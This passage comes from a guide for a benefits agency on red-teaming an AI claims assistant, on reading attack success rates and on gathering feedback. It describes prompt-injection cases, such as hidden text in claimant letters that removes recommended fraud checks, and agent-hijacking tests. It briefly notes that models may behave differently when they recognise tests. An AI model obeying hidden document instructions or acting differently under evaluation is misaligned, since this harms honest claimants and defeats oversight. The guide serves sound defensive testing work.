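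Hidden instructions can also hurt honest people. An employer disputing a former worker's claim could send a letter with hidden text that makes the worker look suspicious.

The bias testing already measures how often a name affects the assistant's recommendation. The red team looks for the particular kinds of file in which it does, such as claims with a gap in work history and a foreign address. The team also has to allow for the assistant giving different recommendations on the same file. If the assistant recommends a fraud check in 4 of 20 runs under one name and 12 of 20 under another, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. A gap of 9 runs to 11 would not be evidence that the name matters. A team that tries dozens of names should repeat any large gap on fresh runs, because a few will appear by chance.

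### Choosing the team

Claims staff and attack specialists find different problems. A fraud investigator can recognize a forged employer's letter or a summary that misses the point of a file, but probably doesn't know how to mislead a language model. A security specialist knows how to do that, but may spend days on a clever attack that wouldn't affect any claimant. Microsoft's red team has needed subject experts to judge outputs that neither its own staff nor another AI model could assess reliably.

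Subject experts can also misjudge how the public will react. Ren and colleagues interviewed someone who worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped to test. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but people who received them from an AI system were often confused or dissatisfied. The claims agency might therefore want its red team to include a caseworker or interpreter who helps people file claims. A team of six could have two claims officers, a fraud investigator, two security specialists and an interpreter.

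The interpreter would also help with documents in other languages. When Microsoft tested a model whose later safety training was only in English, the safeguards carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume this holds for languages with less text to train on.

Deciding how independent the team should be is harder. People inside the project can start at once, know where the weak points are and already have permission to read claim files. Outsiders need time to learn the program, and legal or confidentiality rules may keep them out. But Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly because such testers reduce real and perceived conflicts of interest.

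The interviews by Ren and colleagues include examples of such a conflict. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win. Another group got into the internal systems of a weather prediction service, and furious managers ordered the group to stop. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Closeness to developers can also weaken testing without any pressure from above. One researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults in predictable places and become less creative.

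The study was small, most of its participants were at Chinese companies and universities, and more than half had under a year's experience, so it can't show how common such pressure is in American agencies. But the same thing could happen at the claims agency, which has a backlog, a launch date and a program office that has promised savings.

A sensible compromise is to staff the team with agency employees from outside the program office, plus one or two claims officers on loan. The team leader could report to the agency's chief information security officer and should have the right to send findings directly to the official who will accept the risk. A contractor may not be independent if the program office chooses it, pays it and edits its report.

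The agency must also decide whether the testers should help with repairs. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps testers from judging their own repairs. However, a fix can create a new fault, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that having attackers and defenders work together continuously may be more effective than a single round of testing. The claims agency could let testers advise on repairs but have someone else decide whether a repair worked.

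### Writing the instructions

Testers need to know what the assistant does, which safeguards it has, how to use the test version, which harms matter most and how to record what they find. They should use only invented claims, in a separate copy of the system, and know whom to call if a real claimant's details appear.

The main choice is between open exploration and a fixed list. Exploration can reveal failures that nobody would have put on a list. For example, testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A fixed list makes it easier to compare versions and show that the team covered every priority, but the team may then test nothing else. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed tested a government chatbot by trying to make it produce words from a list of four to five thousand banned terms, so a harmful answer that used none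 of those words would have passed.

The wording of the instructions also seems to affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. For an experiment, they took five real sets of instructions for human testers and rewrote each for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

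The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced the failure the attacker was looking for.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad category | 18.3% |
| | Narrower category | 16.1% |
| | One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | Included | 21.7% |
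| | Not included | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Not included | 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded about 50% more often when the instructions included examples. Broad instructions worked best for physical harm and loss of autonomy, while the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model under attack shifted them by about 1.31, so the type of harm mattered nearly as much as the model. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

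An agency should be careful about copying the combination that did best. The experiment had no human testers, and none of its harms resembles a wrong fraud referral. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than they look, because Feffer and colleagues compared the original sets that had them with those that didn't, rather than adding or removing them. With only five sets, something else about the wording could explain the differences.

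It is safer to use more than one set of instructions and keep a copy of each. Half the claims team could receive one sentence asking them to find ways the assistant might harm a claimant or help a fraudster. The other half could receive the five failures with an example of each, and the two halves could swap after two days. Graders need exact definitions whatever the testers receive. Without them, two graders will disagree about whether a vague summary counts as an invented fact.

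### Running the sessions

Software is better than people at repeating attacks but worse at inventing new kinds. Microsoft built a free tool called PyRIT that generates variations on an attack, sends them to a system and scores the answers. The company had too many products to test by hand, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool let its red team cover many more risks. They still want people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and judge outputs in specialized fields.

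Many practitioners have been less enthusiastic. Of 15 red-teamers who discussed automated tools with Ren and colleagues, 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available. Their complaints included poor accuracy and a bad fit with their work. AI models have improved a great deal since those interviews, and in Feffer and colleagues' experiment the leading commercial model attacked more successfully than the smaller one. The complaint about fit may last longer, since a general tool won't include information about how people cheat on benefit claims.

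Handwritten tests and automated runs work well together. Claims staff could write 50 test claims by hand, and a script could run each one 20 times, for 1,000 runs. If a test claim triggers a failure in one run in ten, a tester who tries it once will miss the failure 90 percent of the time. The chance of seeing it at least once rises to 65 percent with ten runs and 88 percent with 20. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each request 50 times and had people label the results.

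Software can also grade some of the failures, by comparing recommendations before and after a name change or searching a summary for planted details. But an investigator should decide whether a missing letter would have changed the decision.

### Recording and grading findings

Someone who wasn't at the test must be able to reproduce each finding, so the log should contain the exact input, the full output, the version and settings, the number of runs and the number of failures. Ahmad and colleagues also ask testers for a category, a risk level and the reasoning behind that level. Without that reasoning, an official can't tell why one invented date is rated "low" and another "high".

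The claims agency could grade each finding on how much it would hurt someone, how easily it could happen and how often it occurred in repeat runs. An invented record of past fraud deserves a high grade even if it is rare, because a bad scan is enough to cause it and it could send an honest person to investigators. Wrongly formatted dates in a summary should be graded low, even if they appear in most runs. Two people should grade separately, at least one of them from outside the program office.

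| Finding | Failures before the fix | Grade | Owner | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a letter removes a recommended fraud check | 6 of 20 | High | Agency's software lead | 0 of 20 |
| Summary of a blurred scan invents a past fraud | 1 of 20 | High | Vendor's support manager | 0 of 20 |
| Summary omits a doctor's letter late in a long file | 9 of 20 | High | Vendor's support manager | 2 of 20 |
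| Dates appear in the wrong format | 14 of 20 | Low | Agency's software lead | Left as it is |

### Fixing, retesting and reporting

Some faults, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents, can't be fully fixed. Developers can filter documents for such instructions and train models to give them less weight, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say these measures only reduce the risk. They advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. Every document from a claimant is untrusted input, so the agency should also limit what a manipulated assistant can do. It could prevent the assistant from changing a claim's status, and have officers read a random sample of the files that the assistant did not flag for a check.

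The team then repeats every serious attack on the repaired version. In the table, the first two findings both fell to 0 failures in 20 runs, but the evidence is much stronger for the hidden-text repair. If the hidden text still worked 30 percent of the time, the chance of 20 clean runs would be less than one in 1,000, so that repair almost certainly helped. If the assistant still invented a past fraud 5 percent of the time, the chance of 20 clean runs would be 36 percent. The team would need about 60 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. The team should also try new variations of each attack, because a developer may have blocked only the exact wording in the log. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models for this reason.

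The agency should save the red team's attacks, as it does its test claims, and rerun them whenever the model changes, which can happen suddenly. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president ordered agencies to cancel Anthropic contracts.

The final report should go to the official who will accept the risk, the independent reviewer and the program office at the same time. It should state which version the team tested, who was on the team and whom they answered to, how many hours they spent, what they found, what they didn't test, and what is still broken. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without the instructions behind it, so those belong in an appendix. The official can then see, for example,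 that the doctor's letter still goes missing in 2 runs out of 20, and decide whether officers can safely work around that.

### Signs of a weak exercise

A reviewer who wasn't present can still spot several common faults from the paperwork.

| Fault | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| The team tested only the bare model | Every entry in the log is a typed question, with no uploaded documents and no officers |
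| The team answered to the project's manager | The manager received the draft first, and some grades dropped in the final version without a written reason |
| Findings had no owner | The report promises that "the team will look into it" but gives no name or date |
| Nobody retested | The log calls a finding "closed" but shows no second set of runs, or the retest used a different version from the one going into service |
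| Testing began too late | The agency had announced the launch date before the first session, and every fix is a warning to users |

A reviewer who finds two or three of these should ask for more testing before the official signs off, although none of them proves that the assistant is unsafe.

### What agencies have published

GSA has described its work in more detail than most agencies. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had set up an AI safety team and a process for approving "families" of models (*Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*). The team tests each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot), then with one, and then with what Whitman called a "negative" one. The results go to a safety board. A month before Whitman spoke, xAI's Grok had produced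 antisemitic answers, apparently because of a change to its system prompt, so it made sense to test models with several prompts.

A GSA-affiliated programmer has also posted code for a testing tool called ViolentUTF. Its guide to red-teaming covers harms such as toxic language and misinformation. FedScoop asked whether GSA was checking its chatbot for misinformation and using other red-teaming tools, but GSA's spokespeople didn't answer.

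GSA has since built some testing into its USAi platform. Its *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) describes a console where agencies can run standard sets of tests, compare models side by side and export the results for a reviewer. The plan also says that GSA was "preparing" joint evaluations with NIST and with CISA's red-teaming initiative, and that wording was still on the page after an update in May 2026. For its own high-impact uses, GSA requires a test plan and an independent evaluation by the Chief AI Officer or someone that officer chooses. This keeps the evaluation out of the program office, but the officer responsible for it also has to promote AI.

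This work is useful for choosing a model. The claims agency could start with one that GSA has approved and skip some of the general tests for toxic language. It would still have to test whether hidden text in a scanned letter can change a recommendation, because that depends on how its system handles documents.

GAO red-teamed an early version of a chatbot that helps its staff search GAO reports. It started the project in October 2023 and had a prototype within three months. According to FedTech's *Federal Agencies Experiment with Generative AI While Incorporating Safeguards* (2024), GAO ran "preliminary red-teaming exercises to refine security controls" and planned to try a new version with 100 users that summer. GAO was right to test before the wider trial, when the controls were still easy to change.

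The State Department used a larger group to test its chatbot, StateChat. About 150 people, including cybersecurity staff, responsible AI experts and experienced chatbot users, tried it for several weeks, according to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). Several security teams examined whether the system could safely handle sensitive information, and separate testing staff evaluated it against ten categories of risk. The department expanded access only after this testing, reaching 8,000 people over five months. By June 2026 StateChat had more than 62,000 users, MeriTalk reported.

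This mix of program staff, security specialists and independent testers is close to what the claims agency needs. Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) notes that the department offers StateChat as a case study for other agencies. Those agencies can copy the order of the steps, but they can't judge how rigorous the testing was because the playbook omits how many attacks the testers tried and how many worked.

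Homeland Security has published less about its chatbot, DHSChat. The department developed it with experts in cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights and opened it to about 19,000 headquarters staff in December 2024, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024). The article mentions no red-team exercise. Expert review of a design may catch many of the same problems, but it doesn't show what happens when someone tries to break the finished product.

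Homeland Security also joined the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health in a taskforce that NIST announced during the Biden administration. The members agreed to work on joint red-teaming exercises for national security risks, which have little in common with mistakes in a benefits office.

None of these accounts includes the testers' instructions, the number of attempts or the share that succeeded. Agencies have a good reason not to publish working attacks on systems they still use, but they could still publish the number of serious findings of each kind, how many they fixed and how many they retested. The claims agency could put those three numbers in its public inventory entry without helping anyone cheat.

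## What a red-team result can and cannot show

Whether a red-team report lists three serious faults or none, the official who accepts the remaining risk cannot tell from that count how often the assistant will fail in use.

A reproduced failure shows that a system can fail in a particular way. If hidden text in a letter removes a recommended fraud check, and a second tester gets the same result from the same file, then a document can manipulate the assistant, even if a thousand runs on other files are clean. But the failure doesn't show how many claimants will try the trick or how well it would work in letters they write themselves.

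A report with no findings is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or the search may have been weak. In January 2025, NIST described tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers hid instructions in material the model had to read, a technique NIST calls agent hijacking. The upgraded model resisted attacks from earlier tests far better than the old one had. But when the testers wrote new attacks specifically for it, the success rate "increased dramatically". An agency that only reran the old attacks would have thought the model much safer than it was.

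An official should be suspicious of a log that shows no successful attacks of this kind. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition held by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. If the claims agency's six testers try 200 hidden instructions and none works, they may not have found the right one yet.

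The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes the same point about red-teaming in general. It says that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### Why an attack success rate is not an error rate

The agency's accuracy test uses a random sample of claims, so its error rate is an estimate for all the other claims that year. Red-teamers instead pick the files most likely to cause trouble, and when one causes a failure, they try more like it. If 120 of their 1,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 12 percent, but that is no reason to expect 6,000 failures in 50,000 claims.

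To predict the number of failures, the agency also needs to know how often the tested conditions will arise. Suppose 50,000 people file claims each year, one in 1,000 uses a hidden instruction, and the instruction works 30 percent of the time. That makes 50 attempts and 15 successes a year. If someone then posts the wording online and one claimant in 50 copies it the next year, there will be 1,000 attempts and 300 successes, even though the attack success rate is still 30 percent. The first year's claims would be little help in forecasting this increase because they predate the post.

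An attack success rate can also make a system look too safe. If a team tried 500 different attacks and only one worked, but worked every time, the success rate would be 0.2 percent, even though a fraudster needs only that one attack.

### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when a failure is fairly common, it is wrong to treat findings as strong evidence and clean results as nearly worthless. She calculates an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses on a given testing budget.

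For a clean result, the calculation is short. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is either a high one or a low one. As with the 300 clean summaries in the accuracy test, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is 1 minus the failure rate, to the power of n. Dividing the chance under the low rate by the chance under the high rate gives the factor by which a clean result raises the odds of the low rate:

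((1 − low rate) ÷ (1 − high rate))ⁿ

The table applies this to 500 clean trials.

| Rates under comparison | Chance of 500 clean trials at the high rate | Chance at the low rate | Odds of the low rate rise by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.01% | 0.66% | 95.1% | 145 |
| 0.1% or 0.001% | 60.6% | 99.5% | 1.6 |

An official who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 99 percent sure of the low rate in the first case, but only 62 percent sure in the second. The high rate is 100 times the low one in both rows, but the number of failures it predicts differs. At 1 percent, 500 trials should produce about five failures, so seeing none is surprising. At 0.1 percent, they should produce half a failure on average, so seeing none is likely whichever rate is true.

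Rescoring or regrouping the same 500 results can't raise this ceiling. Running more trials can, but Kaur takes 100,000 as a practical maximum. If an agency is trying to tell a failure rate below about 0.0014 percent from a rate half as high, even 100,000 trials without a failure couldn't double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

The evidence an agency needs before launching a system depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that launching a bad system is 100 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one, and that the system is equally likely to be good or bad before testing. If a good system fails 0.5 percent of the time and a bad one fails 1 percent of the time, Kaur calculates that the agency would need 915 trials without a failure to justify launching. If the rates are 0.05 percent and 0.1 percent, it would need 9,204.

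Kaur's most surprising result comes from comparing a log with no failures to a log with exactly one. The table uses 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful prompts, and compares two possible failure rates: the one in the first column and half of it. The row for 0.2 percent applies Kaur's formula to a rate that is not in her table.

| Higher rate | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
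|---|---|---|
| 1% | Favors the lower rate 13.7 times | Favors the lower rate 6.8 times |
| 0.5% | Favors the lower rate 3.7 times | Favors the lower rate 1.8 times |
| 0.2% | Favors the lower rate 1.7 times | Favors the higher rate 1.2 times |
| 0.1% | Favors the lower rate 1.3 times | Favors the higher rate 1.5 times |
| 0.01% | Favors the lower rate 1.03 times | Favors the higher rate 1.9 times |

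With 520 trials, a clean log is stronger evidence than a log with one failure whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13 percent. In the top two rows, even a log with one failure is evidence of the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced more failures. The two results support different rates, with the clean log the stronger evidence, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

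All of this concerns how often a failure happens. Kaur agrees that one reproduced failure still nearly settles whether it can happen at all, while clean trials barely affect the answer. The official therefore has to decide which question matters for each kind of fault. The rate is what matters for wrongly formatted dates, but the possibility matters more for hidden instructions, because a fraudster who learns of a trick that works can reuse it and tell others.

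### What counts as a trial

Kaur's results depend on two assumptions that a red team can easily break: the trials are roughly independent, and the rule for what counts as a failure stays the same.

Running 50 test claims 20 times each gives 1,000 runs, but runs of the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per claim and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but an agency that used 1,000 in the formula for a clean result would badly overstate its evidence.

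Published reports don't always include enough information to make this correction. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 test prompts. But it had collected five answers to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate from the report how often a single answer was harmful.

The problem is greater when a skilled tester adjusts each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts. To get a second trial, the agency would need another tester to start over without seeing the first one's notes.

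One good red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. Suppose a team would break a dangerous system 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If it fails to break the assistant, the odds that the assistant is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. If the team would instead break an acceptable system 85 percent of the time, five campaigns that all failed to break the assistant would multiply the odds by only 7.6. Kaur made up these percentages as illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real red team.

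The claims agency could roughly gauge its red team's ability by planting a fault. It could switch off the filter for hidden instructions in one copy of the assistant, give that copy to testers without telling them, and see whether they notice. Kaur calls such a system a positive control, and says that laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their testers find the fault. If two pairs of testers both miss the planted fault, their clean report on the real version is very little evidence that it has no faults.

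The agency can also get more from the same budget through its choice of scoring rule. The team could count a failure only when hidden text changes the recommendation, or whenever any trace of the text appears in the summary. The broader rule will catch more failures, so a few hundred trials may be enough to measure a problem that would otherwise be too rare. The agency has to choose the rule before the session starts, and the report should say which rule it used.

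Even a perfect set of trials applies only to the kind of input the testers used. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Claims invented for a test should therefore look as untidy as real ones.

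### Comparing two attack success rates

The agency will probably want to compare rates, either between two vendors or before and after a repair. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), such a comparison is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: both rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second is measurement validity: each rate accurately measures its intended quantity.

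Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that failed the first condition. One attack method had a success rate of 89 percent and another had 31 percent, but the first was scored on its best answer from 392 tries at each harmful request, while the second had only one try. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time. They liken the published comparison to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

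They also tried a very simple attack on the language model Llama 2, sending each plain request 50 times with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. In an earlier study, the most successful of 17 more elaborate methods scored 88 percent on the same model, although that study used a different judge to decide which answers were harmful. Much of the apparent effectiveness of such methods may come from the number of tries.

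The claims agency could make the same mistake with vendors' reports. Suppose a hidden instruction works in 5 percent of runs on two identical products. One vendor reports the share of runs that succeeded, which is 5 percent. The other vendor tries each attack 20 times, counts it as successful if any run succeeds, and reports about 64 percent.

Measurement validity can fail because of the test items. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such requests will get a high attack success rate even though answering them is not a failure.

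The judge can also distort the rate. If a judge catches a certain share of real failures and wrongly flags a certain share of harmless answers, the rate it reports will on average be:

share caught × true rate + share wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Two systems that fail equally often can get different red-team results because the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose both systems fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless answers, so the reported failure rate is 46 percent. For the second, it catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless answers, so the reported rate is 60 percent and the second system looks clearly worse.

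This could easily happen if the agency uses software to look for invented facts and one vendor's product writes longer summaries than the other's. Investigators should check a sample of the software's verdicts for each product separately. The agency should also test both products with the same attacks, number of tries and definition of success. Testers should get the same instructions for both, since the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues showed that wording alone can shift the rate.

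Chouldechova and colleagues describe red-teaming, even when it produces no rates, as a useful "existence proof" that can reveal problems nobody had thought of.

### The "security theater" argument

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether the practice deserved so much confidence. They examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what to report afterward.

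All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in published examples of harmful output. Testers with short time slots sometimes kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

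No developer held back a model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can fix the faults that red-teaming finds. The stronger complaint is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed them. The six cases are old, and Feffer and colleagues could only use what companies had made public. Still, their criticism would apply to a claims agency that wrote "the system has undergone red-teaming" in its impact assessment and attached no log.

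*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) also raises concerns about reassurance, but focuses on who decides what counts as harm. It compares AI companies with early social media platforms, whose employees judged harmful content by their own instincts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. The paper is an essay, not a study, but the same danger is plausible in a benefits office. Testers with steady salaries might grade as "low" a three-week payment delay that a claimant behind on rent would consider serious.

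Another objection is that some harms don't come from the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current practice focuses on flaws in models and neglects the organizations and people around them. They want red-teaming to begin when someone first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired.

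The claims assistant could resist every attack and still cause harm. If it doubles the number of referrals and the agency hires no more investigators, honest claimants could wait months instead of weeks. If managers start to judge officers by how many files they process per hour, the officers may stop opening the files. Test claims would not reveal either problem, but spending an hour reviewing the staffing plan and talking to a few officers might. Majumdar and colleagues offer no evidence that their broader approach catches more harm, and they accept that it would be hard to coordinate. The agency could ask many of the same questions in the impact assessment, which it has to write anyway.

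Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether red-teaming can give reliable and reproducible results. The outcome can vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. This variation is mainly a problem when a team finds nothing, because another team might have found something. Anyone with the log can check an individual finding by running the same file again.

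An agency that uses two teams can compare their findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds eight faults and the other finds ten, with four in common. If each team had the same chance of finding every fault, the total would be about 8 × 10 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which would leave about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy faults first.

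### From a finding to a measurement

The same 2024 paper offers the best reply to the charge that red-teaming is theater. In all six exercises, red-teaming uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A red team can change its approach when it sees something odd, while a benchmark tests only for failures its designers thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes red-teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that teams sometimes miss them.

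Once a red team has found a fault, the agency can measure how common it is. For example, the red team found that the assistant left out a doctor's letter, late in one long file, in 9 of 20 runs. In the agency's random sample of 800 claims, 24, or 3 percent, have an important letter in a similar position, which suggests about 1,500 such claims a year. The agency then picks 200 such claims at random from last year's files, runs the assistant once on each, and finds the letter missing from 60 summaries. At that rate, the assistant would omit an important letter from the summaries of about 450 claims a year.

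It took both methods to produce that number. The red team's 45 percent came from a single file that testers had chosen because it was difficult. The original sample would have contained only about seven omissions of this kind, and reviewers might not have noticed what those omissions had in common.

### Matching each claim to a method

NIST has tried combining red-teaming with other tests in a program called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Under the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether a system can do what its developer claims, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines what happens when people use it normally. NIST says that field testing alongside the other two can show "whether, how often, and for whom" a system helps or harms.

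NIST reported that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, for tasks such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers. Although these tasks have little to do with benefit fraud, the pilot's division of work suits the claims agency, which also needs to know what the assistant can do, how it fails and what happens when officers use it.

Red teams are least likely to study whether the assistant improves on current practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely measuring what people could do without the AI system. That paper is about people who want to cause harm, but the same gap exists here. A list of 14 faults in the assistant doesn't show whether officers working without it make fewer mistakes. The red team could also give its forged letters to officers, which would show whether the assistant is easier to fool than they are,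 but only with those letters.

| Claim about the assistant | What a red team can contribute | What else the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| A document can manipulate it | Proof, if one attack works and someone else can reproduce it. A clean log doesn't prove the opposite. | Checks of real uploads for hidden text, to learn how often claimants try it |
| It errs in under 5% of claims | Kinds of error to look for, but no estimate of the rate | An accuracy test on a random sample, with experts' answers |
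| It treats groups alike | Evidence against the claim, if changing only a name reliably changes the recommendation. It can't confirm the claim. | Error rates for each group, from samples large enough to reveal a gap that matters |
| It improves on current practice | A comparison of how easily the same forged letters fool the assistant and the officers | A trial that randomly assigns claims to officers with and without the assistant, then field testing |

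## Gathering feedback from staff and the public

The tests described so far check for failures that someone at the agency thought of. Claimants, the advisers who help them and the officers who use the assistant will know of others. For example, an adviser might point out that farm employers often send pay records weeks late, so an honest seasonal worker's file looks incomplete when the assistant first reads it.

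### What agencies must ask for

For a high-impact use, OMB requires agencies to give end users and the public "an option" to submit feedback, "where appropriate", during the AI's design, development and use. Agencies must then use that feedback to inform their decisions about the AI. The claims assistant's end users are the officers. An email address on the agency's website would arguably meet the requirement to offer a way to submit feedback, as long as someone reads the messages.

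M-25-21 also lists ways to collect feedback, which OMB recommends but doesn't require:

1. watching people use the system
2. asking for comments, either through a notice in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) or on a form with space for open answers
3. surveying people after they have used a service
4. holding public hearings or meetings
5. any other transparent process that gets meaningful input from the affected groups

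OMB asked for more in M-24-10. Agencies with rights-impacting AI had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and ask what they thought of the agency's approach to the safeguards. If the feedback led an agency to conclude that a use would cause more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to go ahead with it. OMB's 2024 list of methods also included outreach to federal employee groups and unions, which is missing from the 2025 list. Agencies can now wait for affected people to write in instead of having to seek them out.

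Waiting to gather feedback is reasonable for some tools. Few people have useful opinions about software they have never seen, and a hearing on every high-impact use would take staff away from testing. Waiting makes less sense for a system that could delay thousands of people's benefits, because many of those people will never learn that there is anything to comment on.

Fraud detection poses another difficulty because an agency that explains exactly what triggers a flag also teaches people how to avoid one. OMB advised in 2024 that consulting the person under investigation is impractical but consulting a representative group may be appropriate. That advice isn't in M-25-21, but it still suits the claims agency. The agency could ask a panel of benefits advisers which documents their clients struggle to get, without telling the advisers how the assistant weighs a missing document.

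### When a survey needs clearance

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get OMB's approval before it collects information from the public, which can delay a survey by months. The Department of Energy's *Collection of Information* defines this to include identical questions put to ten or more people. Federal employees don't count toward the ten unless the answers are for general statistical purposes.

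Most agencies estimate that clearance takes six to nine months, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which the government publishes for its staff. That usually includes at least three months of public comment, in periods of 60 and 30 days. If the claims agency wants to launch the assistant in June and survey claimants from the first day, it should start on the survey the previous September. It can save some time by drafting the detailed request to OMB during the first comment period.

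There are several ways to learn something sooner:

- The agency can question its own officers at any time.
- It can run a usability test with nine claimants, which keeps it below the threshold of ten.
- It can hold a public meeting or publish a general request for comments. A rule quoted by OIRA, the OMB office that reviews these requests, exempts both. The exemption for written comments applies only if people don't have to give personal details beyond what identifies them, so the agency couldn't require commenters to state their age or first language.
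- It may qualify for a quicker route. *Paperwork Reduction Act Fast Track Process*, an older government web page, describes one for qualitative feedback on how an agency delivers its services.

OMB can also grant emergency clearance, with shorter comment periods or none, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains. This clearance lasts at most six months. Internal delays don't count as emergencies, according to the government's guide, so a program office that overlooks the survey until a month before launch won't qualify.

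M-25-21 encourages agencies to ask OMB whether a particular consultation needs clearance. The claims agency should ask before it writes the questions, because the answer may affect which method it chooses.

### Choosing a method

Each method reaches some people and misses others. OMB's list does not name the methods in the last two rows of the table, but both would suit the claims assistant.

| Method | When to use it | What it can reveal | Whom or what it misses |
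|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test | Before launch, on a working prototype | Whether officers open the file behind a summary, and whether claimants understand a letter about a fraud check | People with no time to volunteer, and any problem too rare to appear among a few testers |
| Request for comments | While the agency can still change the design | Legal objections, and faults that similar systems have had elsewhere | People who don't follow federal notices, which probably includes most claimants |
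| Survey after a decision | After launch, continuously | Long delays, confusing letters and differences between offices | People who gave up on their claims, and those still waiting for a decision |
| Public meeting | Before launch, and again after a serious fault | What a delay does to someone, such as a missed rent payment | People who work shifts, live far away or don't want to draw attention to their claims |
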